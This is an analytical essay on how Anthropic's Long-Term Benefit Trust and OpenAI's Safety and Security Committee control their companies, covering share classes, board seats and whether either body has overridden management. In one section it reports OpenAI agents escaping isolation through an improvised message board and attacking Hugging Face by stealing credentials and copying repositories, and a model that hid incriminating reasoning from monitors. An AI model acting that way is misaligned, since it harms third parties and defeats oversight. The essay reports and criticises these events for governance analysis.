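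The secrecy also left the press guessing what the Trust could do. Four days before the agreement became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust could block important decisions. The certificate that loops examined gave the Trust only advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees would have had to work through the directors they elected to stop such an action. Anthropic had already presented its business to prospective investors before the agreement became public.

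The details that emerged partly support both Stein-Perlman and Anthropic. His fear of Amazon and Google was exaggerated, at least under the current share structure, and 85% is a demanding threshold. But he was right that people with a financial interest in Anthropic could overrule the trustees. The designers argue that this power protects stockholders from trustees who go wrong, and the argument has some force. Without it, a group that chooses its own members could make the same mistake for decades without anyone being able to correct it. However, stockholders could use the power just as easily to overrule trustees who are right about a danger.

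Publishing the rules can't settle whether trustees are deterred either, since clear rules could reassure or frighten them. One document may also still be missing. Loops had noticed that the certificate referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing with that name. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer matter.

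### Accountability among five people

Trustees who choose their own successors may seem to answer to nobody. Neither investors nor the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect, can vote them out. Over time, they could become a group of like-minded friends or stop paying attention.

Morley and colleagues point out that the directors of hospitals and other nonprofits choose their successors much as the trustees do. They also argue that one-year terms make the trustees reconsider each other's performance often. The hospital comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attorney general can act against a nonprofit hospital's directors if they neglect their duties, whereas the Trust's designers left that role to the company and some of its stockholders.

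The short terms also have a drawback, because a trustee who annoys her colleagues can lose her seat within a year without being accused of anything. This matters most for a trustee who wants to confront the company when the others would rather wait. A single term of, say, five years would let her act without worrying about reappointment, but it would also make it harder to remove a trustee who did nothing.

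The trustees are not entirely independent of Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, its nominating committee now hears about each new appointment in advance, and the trustees elect a majority of that board. Trustees and directors may keep each other honest, but they may also come to depend on each other's approval. No one outside Anthropic has a regular role in choosing trustees. A more open process could, for example, let an independent scientific body nominate one of them.

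Anthropic's first annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, which gives outsiders some account of the trustees' views. The trustees can use it to criticise the company publicly, though the company publishes the report. It would be easier to judge whether the trustees are doing their job if they also published regular statements of their own, including the reasons for a trustee's departure or a long vacancy.

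### Few specialists in AI safety

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the Trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The current trustees appear to have little professional background in AI safety. Christiano, who had founded an AI safety research organisation, left in April 2024, and none of the four trustees who joined later had made a career in the field. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

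The best reply is that the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and someone who judges people well can do that without knowing how to test a model. They also have other relevant experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make major decisions quickly and with poor information. Fontaine knows how governments think about dangerous technologies, and Stubbs has advised the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. AI safety is a small field, so many of its specialists have worked for the leading companies or have friends there. Trustees from outside the field may find it easier to be independent.

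This reply would be more convincing if the trustees had elected specialists to the board. Three of the directors they elected were still serving in October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. All three know how to run or finance a large organisation, and Narasimhan works in an industry that has to prove its products safe, but none of them is known for work on AI safety.

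The lack of specialists matters most when a danger is technical and the company's own researchers disagree about it. If Anthropic's executives told the trustees a model was safe enough to release, the trustees could ask to see the evidence. According to Morley and colleagues, they can also request resources, which might include help from the company's researchers. But they would first have to know what to ask for, and those researchers work for the company the trustees are checking. Even one trustee who could understand the test results without help, or a small staff of independent experts, would make the Trust much less dependent on the executives' word.

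## How much control does the Trust have since Anthropic's shares were listed in 2026?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, as it did before the company listed its shares in November 2026. Investors used to elect one of the other three, but since the listing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders decides all three elections and almost every other stockholder vote. Outside investors' votes therefore pose little threat to the Trust's control. But the Trust has a majority of only one on the board, and the founders and employees may be able to take that majority away if they act together.

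### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic sold its stock at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft prospectus before pricing, listed 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Buyers wanted more, and Anthropic raised the number to 980 million and set a price above that range (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale also used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

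The public bought Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Seven technology companies bought a further 313 million shares at the same price, for about $26 billion, but they got non-voting Class N stock. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The equal price suggests that the vote was worth very little, though these companies make chips or run data centres and may have wanted a closer relationship with a large customer. Class N stock also generally turns into Class A when it is sold to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets the vote.

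| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
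| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The November draft describes these classes almost exactly as the October one did, except that Anthropic would authorise the employees' Class E stock just before the sale closed rather than when it closed. The employees' rights would therefore exist before the new public stockholders arrived.

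The Trust's share has no economic rights, so the Trust would lose nothing if one of its decisions cut Anthropic's value by 10%. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the OpenAI Foundation $13 billion. Anthropic's design is better on this point because its controlling body has no investment to protect.

### How one share outvotes billions

The founders hold a majority of the general vote but own far less than half of the company. According to Lichtenberg, the October filing shows that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. The filing also makes it possible to estimate the company's total number of shares. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion.

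Dividing $1.5 trillion by the listing price of $83 gives a second estimate of about 18 billion shares. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new Class A and Class N shares in November, which could explain most of the difference between the two estimates. On either estimate, the founders own between 9% and 10% of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The October figures imply an even smaller stake of about 1.4%.

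The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes changes as other shares are issued. If there are 10 billion Class A shares with one vote each, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, that rises to about 11.04 billion. The company can therefore keep raising money from the public without reducing the founders' majority.

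The founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A stockholder voted against them. They can also vote their own Class A shares, at least 9% of that class, which adds about four and a half percentage points and gives them close to 55% of the general vote. The October filing warned that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

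Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Afterwards the seven would own just under 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could even give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. One advantage is that the founders can donate stock without losing votes, a loss that discourages founders at most companies from giving. But it also means that the people with the most votes could one day bear almost none of the financial cost of their decisions, whether they were careful or reckless with a dangerous technology.

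That day is some way off. At $83 a share, each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, and each would have about $4 billion left after fulfilling the pledge. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, the seven founders would together lose about $14 billion on paper, most of which they intend to give away.

A majority of the founders must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise it generally follows the split among the Class A votes, as Popular AI explains, which would give outside investors a great deal of influence. The members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. If all seven take a side on a yes-or-no question, at least four will agree. But if one abstains or leaves, a three-to-three split would leave the decision to the Class A stockholders, so an investor who wants to win a vote at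 Anthropic has reason to try to divide the founders.

Existing investors had a chance to object. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares. Investors may have valued a successful listing more than votes they rarely used.

The listing greatly reduced the stake investors need to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. While Anthropic was private, they needed 2% of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at the listing price. Now $2 million worth of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at $83. A hedge fund could use this right to complain that the directors had sacrificed too much profit, and a group of investors worried about AI safety could complain that the directors had sacrificed too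 little, though neither would find it easy to win.

### Seven seats and a majority of one

The general vote decides only three of the seven board seats, so the founders' 50.1% does not give them control of the board. In early October 2026, according to loops, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

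Razavi's seat gave investors a voice and some protection. If she did not approve certain new issues of stock, such as an employee option plan, provisions protecting existing holdings from dilution took effect. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that since the listing, the founders' share has decided the elections for all three seats outside the Trust's control. Someone investors favor can still serve on the board, but only with the founders' support.

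The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if they all vote the same way, so the founders' side needs to persuade just one of them. This is probably the easiest way for the founders to prevail over the Trust, and it requires no special rule. Directors have to use their own judgment, and the chief executive may sincerely persuade one of them that he is right. The trustees can remove that director afterwards, but by then the model may be on sale.

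The "designated" director's seat is also less secure than the Trust's other three, because the board's nominating committee can put her election, or her removal without an accusation of misconduct, to an employee vote. Neither the founders nor the employees can use this procedure alone, because the founders hold no Class E stock and need the employees' votes, and the employees vote only if the committee objects first.

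One of Anthropic's founders already sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. Because the Trust has this power, Nasdaq's rules allow a founder to help decide whether to challenge the Trust's choice of director.

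She is only one member, so she would presumably need others on the committee to agree. Boards normally choose their own committee members, so four united Trust directors could probably replace her. They would have to act before a dispute over the designated seat, because three directors could not outvote the founders' three.

The table shows how a dispute over the designated seat would change a vote that split the directors between the Trust and the founders.

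| Situation | With the Trust | With the founders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust fills all four seats with directors who support it | 4 | 3 | The Trust's side wins |
| The employees reject the Trust's choice and the designated seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| The designated director sides with the founders and the employees block her removal | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |

A tied board vote usually favours the executives. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would win every tied vote for the founders' side. Even without it, a motion that gets only half the votes fails, so the Trust's directors couldn't stop a release or dismiss the chief executive with a tied vote, and the executives could carry on with their plans. A tie would help the Trust's side mainly on matters that need the board's approval, such as a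 merger.

The vacancy in October had already put the board in this position, with three directors elected by the Trust and three by others. No founder or employee had to challenge anyone for this to happen. The Trust lacked a majority because it had a seat to fill, and the chief executive had the deciding vote while the seat was empty.

The third row of the table shows a worse problem for the Trust. It loses one vote when a seat is empty, but if a designated director sides with the founders, it loses a vote and they gain one. A similar problem could arise when the Trust tries to replace a director at the end of her term, because Delaware law normally lets a director stay until someone succeeds her. If the employees rejected the successor, the founders might keep a director whom the trustees had wanted to replace.

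A vote could also strengthen the Trust. Suppose the committee objected to a director because she wanted stricter safety testing, but most employees supported her. The executives would then struggle to portray her as an outsider imposed by trustees who did not understand the company. OpenAI's directors had no such way to learn, before the 2023 crisis began, whether employees would support them, and a vote might have gone against them.

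Even with all four seats, the Trust has less power over founders than OpenAI's nonprofit had over Altman. It can remove only the directors it elects. If its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he could stay on the board, and he and his co-founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote. That would put him in a much stronger position than Altman was in after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. Altman lost his board seat along with his job, and he was back at work within five days.

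### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed end date. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds it, so at least five would have to leave. The Class A stockholders would then hold the entire general vote and could elect three directors against the founders' wishes, while the Trust would still elect its four.

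The new voters would include funds, employees and perhaps charities that had kept the shares founders gave them. If the seven founders fulfil their pledges, they will give away about 1.3 billion shares, or more than 7% of the company. Amazon and Google's Class N stock would still carry no general vote. But someone who wanted to take over Anthropic could buy that stock from them, and it would generally convert into voting Class A stock.

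Anthropic has arranged for its board to divide into three groups of similar size once the Class F share is gone, with each director serving for three years. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up for election each year. If each group contained one director elected by the general vote, an outsider would have to win at three annual meetings to fill all three of those seats. Delaware law normally allows stockholders to remove members of such a board early only for good cause. Even after winning all three seats, the outsider would still face four directors elected by the Trust.

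Companies once favoured staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have switched to electing every director annually this century, KSL reports. Anthropic might want to avoid annual elections because they make directors more responsive to stockholders, for example on executives' pay or strategy. If a bidder planned to raise profits by cutting back on safety, a two-year delay would give the Trust's directors time to find another solution.

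Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would at least have more power over the board than anyone else, and the founders would no longer be guaranteed three directors, who need only one more vote for a majority. But the founders now protect the Trust, because nobody else can win a general vote against them. After they leave, investors could win such votes, and the Trust's safety would depend more on the rules for changing it.

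The company has also considered what would happen if the Trust lost its share to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The remaining protection would mainly be the duty to balance profit against the public benefit, which Anthropic considered insufficient when it created the Trust.

### Who controls Anthropic now?

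Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that its arrangements for the future "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The first argument is in tension with Anthropic's stated reason for creating the Trust in 2023, which was to have people without a financial stake choose most of the directors. Each founder now has a stake worth about $20 billion, and so a financial interest in raising the share price.

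The founders could reply that somebody has to hold the general vote, and that public investors would be worse stewards of the mission. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The founders started the company, know the technology, and have promised to give away most of what they earn from it. But Anthropic could have kept control from investors just as well by giving the 50.1% to the Trust. The best argument against doing so is that a handful of trustees who choose their own successors would then have had almost unlimited power. Dividing control lets the founders and the Trust resist each other if either strays from the mission, but it also gives the Trust less power to override the people who run the company.

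Large investors have fought for years against companies with several classes of stock, because insiders keep the votes while the public puts up the money. Their concern is partly selfish, but the rest of the public shares some of it. If founders become careless or prove bad at running a company that makes dangerous technology, it would help if somebody could replace them. Anthropic's investors can't do this, and the Trust can do it only through the board, where four directors must agree.

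Investors have nevertheless become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes because investors are eager to buy, and stockholder returns don't measure harm to anyone else.

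Mowshowitz concludes that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through their Class F share. He is probably right that they will run it, but the share explains only part of their power. Dario Amodei is also chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The Class F share protects the founders' three board seats and lets them win stockholder votes, but it can't stop a majority of the directors, such as the Trust's four, from removing either Amodei from those positions.

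If the founders matter most, their attitude to safety is more important than the Trust's formal powers. Mowshowitz found the filing discouraging because he thought it played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is weak evidence of what the founders believe, because lawyers write it to satisfy regulators and avoid lawsuits, and its readers are investors who may not want to hear about forgone profits. Still, people who rely on a prospectus when they buy shares will feel entitled to complain if the company later makes a large sacrifice that the prospectus barely mentioned.

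Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve Anthropic's mission, or it might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees who think like the founders and trustees who defer to them will make the same choices as long as the founders are right, so the difference would show only in a disagreement.

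It is also unclear which disagreements would reach the Trust's directors. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so directors elected by the Trust are well placed to hear about a dangerous model. But Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release such a model. If the executives can make that decision themselves, all four of the Trust's directors would have to agree and bring the matter to a vote in time. They would face founders and colleagues whose wealth depends on the company, some of whom might be right that the model was safe enough.

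## Has either body acted against its company's commercial interest?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has acted against the company's commercial interest at least on a small scale. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not publicly known to have done anything comparable. Both companies held back powerful models in 2026, which probably cost them some revenue. But executives announced those decisions, and there is little sign that the committee or the Trust had to force the companies to make them.

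### Two formal requests for delay

Before the trial, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used its power. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published days after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether it had halted a release. He later testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review.

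The testimony does not give the dates of the committee's two requests, the models involved or the length of the delays. The committee has had its current authority since September 2024, so about two-thirds of the period Kolter described came before the October 2025 restructuring. If each request was equally likely to come at any time in that period, the chance that at least one came after the restructuring is only slightly better than even.

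The cost to the company is just as hard to judge. Waiting a week for a missing test costs little when a company releases several models a year, and executives may have agreed that the model was not ready, which would explain the lack of resistance. But if the committee held back a flagship model for a month while a competitor launched its own, and the company complied at some cost to investors, that would be a modest override of their interests.

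The informal delays may matter more. A committee can slow a release without accusing anyone of recklessness by refusing to finish its review until it has seen the evidence. Executives who expect to be asked for that evidence will also run the tests earlier next time.

### Who held back Astra?

OpenAI took several expensive precautions with its Astra models in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until August 28. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was also pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model.

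In late September, OpenAI postponed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which also raised the risk of unauthorised behaviour, and it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

According to the public record, the company itself decided on these delays. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it paused work on Astra in August, rated the model Critical on September 1 or released it two days later. Management also had its own reasons for caution. Another attack by OpenAI's agents would have been very damaging for a company planning to list its shares, and the announcement about GPT-6.1 came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

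Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that AI companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI paused by choice, whereas the committee exists for cases in which the company would not choose to pause.

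The committee presumably did have to decide whether Astra could go on sale. If the committee's approval right works as the agreement with California's attorney general requires, OpenAI needed its consent for the September 3 release. There was a good case for consenting. In a simulation OpenAI built from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, partly because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

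The committee could also have withheld approval until OpenAI finished updating its Preparedness Framework, which contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that it rated Astra Critical without having done so. OpenAI had promised an update on August 18. The committee may have thought, defensibly, that the safeguards mattered more than the document, but a company can easily fit a standard to a model it has already built and wants to sell.

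### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face attack?

The attack tested whether the committee learns of a danger in time. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but from May 12 they communicated through an improvised message board inside the company's systems. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later.

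About 700 agents then took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and realised only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

Continuing the tests was clearly a safety and security decision, so it was the committee's responsibility. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Either nobody had, and the committee had no chance to prevent the attack, or it knew about the signs and let the tests continue. Neither possibility is flattering, though a part-time committee could reasonably have missed the importance of a message board that OpenAI's own engineers did not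 understand at first.

After the incident, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing it with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI was quite open about an embarrassing failure, but it is unclear how much of that openness the committee asked for.

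The committee also relies on safety staff whom the company manages. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). It is undisputed that by mid-August the company had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and its former head of mission alignment, as Axios reported. Whatever the reasons, each departure of an experienced safety researcher makes it harder for a committee without its own staff to ask good questions.

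### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

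*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three researchers described their dismissals publicly. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and never in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

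OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics. The researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

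Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI may have withheld details partly to protect the three people involved. But without those details, the remaining staff do not know which conversations with outside evaluators are safe, and that uncertainty can discourage them from talking to evaluators even if every accusation is true.

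The three researchers addressed their open letter of October 8 to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

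In the published accounts of the dispute, only the company responds, and the committee is mentioned only as a recipient of the letter. The committee may have made enquiries in private, and it had good reason to, because part-time directors depend on employees who are willing to bring them bad news. The Foundation is entitled to reasonable access to OpenAI's employees, so the committee could have interviewed the researchers' colleagues. It could also have hired a law firm, as the board did after the 2023 crisis. Publishing even a short conclusion would have reassured staff that someone other than their managers had looked at the evidence.

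OpenAI did meet one of the researchers' requests. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. That eased the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. But OpenAI had promised this before it dismissed them, so keeping the promise is little evidence that either the letter or the committee had influence.

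### California goes to court

The strongest known response to the attack came from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. His office announced an investigation in early September, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement with California. Bonta also revealed that he had subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into its models' hacking risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

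Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He wants the court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

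The lawsuit shows that Bonta was serious about his promise to watch OpenAI closely. It is weaker evidence about the structure he helped to preserve, because a state can accuse any company of poor security and misleading the public, whether or not a nonprofit controls it. If Bonta wins, a judge will impose safety measures on OpenAI, even though its controlling nonprofit could have demanded its own without going to court. The committee may already have demanded some of these measures, but Bonta evidently did not think the company had done enough.

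### A new director and a slow start on spending

OpenAI kept its promise to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, ahead of the October 28 deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

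Anthropic's Trust has lacked a specialist like Christiano since he left it in 2024. When he was appointed, he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that the committee's work was "more important and more challenging than ever". He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote. He also kept a post as a technical adviser at the US government's AI standards centre, where he has had to withdraw from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

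The attorneys general deserve some of the credit for Christiano's appointment, since their agreements with OpenAI required a second nonprofit-only director. But the agreements did not require an AI safety researcher willing to criticise the industry, so OpenAI did more than the minimum. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. That may explain the timing, but Christiano's vote on the committee counts the same whatever the motive.

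Still, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In November 2025 the committee had four members, and Kolter was the only one who was not also on the Group's board. If nobody has left since, Kolter and Christiano are now two of its five members and need only one other member's agreement for the committee to halt a release.

Directors can have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth even if they own no shares in OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the company signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and both Altman and another board member, Adam D'Angelo, owned stakes in Cerebras. This does not show that either made a bad decision. But a supplier of computing power gains when OpenAI trains and sells more models, so a director with shares in that supplier has one more reason to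 hope that nothing slows OpenAI's growth.

The Foundation has been more visible as a charity than as an overseer. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and announced that month that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its priority programmes include curing diseases and "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks and is led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. As of September, the Foundation still had no chief executive.

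A billion dollars is far more than the $41 million the OpenAI Foundation gave away the year before, but only about 0.5% of its stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. An ordinary private foundation with assets of that size would have to spend about 5% of them a year, or $10 billion. The Foundation can fairly reply that nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, and that rushed grants are often bad.

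None of this spending goes against the company's interests, and some of it may save OpenAI money. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also supported it, but they appeared to pay from their corporate budgets. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation is paying for things OpenAI would otherwise have paid for itself.

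### What the Trust has done at Anthropic

The Trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to choose directors. Its first director was due in 2023 under the original plan, but Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, did not join the board until May 2024. Reed Hastings followed in May 2025, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. The Trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board at least ten months before Narasimhan joined.

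It was not always clear who had chosen each director. Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, and loops inferred by elimination that he must hold one of the board seats the Trust fills.

The Trust's majority on the board then lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on October 7. Anthropic made some of its most important decisions of the year while the Trust lacked a majority. It confidentially filed draft documents for its stock market listing in June, as Kahn reported, and amended its certificate of incorporation in September. It also publicly released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which it had withheld in April.

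Good directors are hard to find, and conflicts of interest rule out many people who know the AI industry. The trustees may also have wanted a new director to start at the time of the listing. But the long vacancy suggests that they did not expect a serious dispute with management, because they would have hurried to fill the seat if they had.

Anthropic's board also consults the Trust before approving changes to the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has used since 2023 to decide what tests and safeguards its models need. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz likewise concluded from the company's October filing that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

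This change made Anthropic more attractive to investors, because a company that stops alone could lose its customers to competitors. There is also a respectable safety argument that a careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones. The trustees may have found that argument convincing. If they didn't, they could object when consulted but had no veto, so they would have had to persuade the directors they had elected.

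The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report* would be evidence of an override only if it described a decision they had changed, in enough detail for others to check.

Withholding Mythos Preview in April was probably Anthropic's most costly act of restraint that year. The trustees may well have discussed it as advisers, but Anthropic announced it as its own decision. Its executives could see for themselves that a model able to break into well-defended systems might be misused, so they might have done the same without the Trust.

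### How to read a record without vetoes

Neither the committee nor the Trust is publicly known to have vetoed a release against management's wishes. This may be because executives drop plans they know the committee would reject, or because the committee and the trustees go along with whatever executives propose.

A lack of vetoes is only weak evidence that a controlling body is passive, because executives usually anticipate a strong body's wishes, so it rarely needs to veto anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong body has a 10% chance of issuing a public veto in any given year and a passive one has a 1% chance. Someone who at first thinks a body is equally likely to be strong or passive should lower her estimate that it is strong from 50% to about 48% after one year without a veto, and to about 38% after five. Other plausible figures give a similar result as long as strong bodies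 rarely use their power.

Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee asked for delays and for missing data, so it probably does not approve everything. But it may object only when doing so would do little harm to the company's business. At Anthropic, the empty seats are evidence against the idea that executives were anticipating the Trust's wishes. The Trust had no board majority between May and October 2026, so executives had little reason to fear one, though they might still have respected the trustees' advice.

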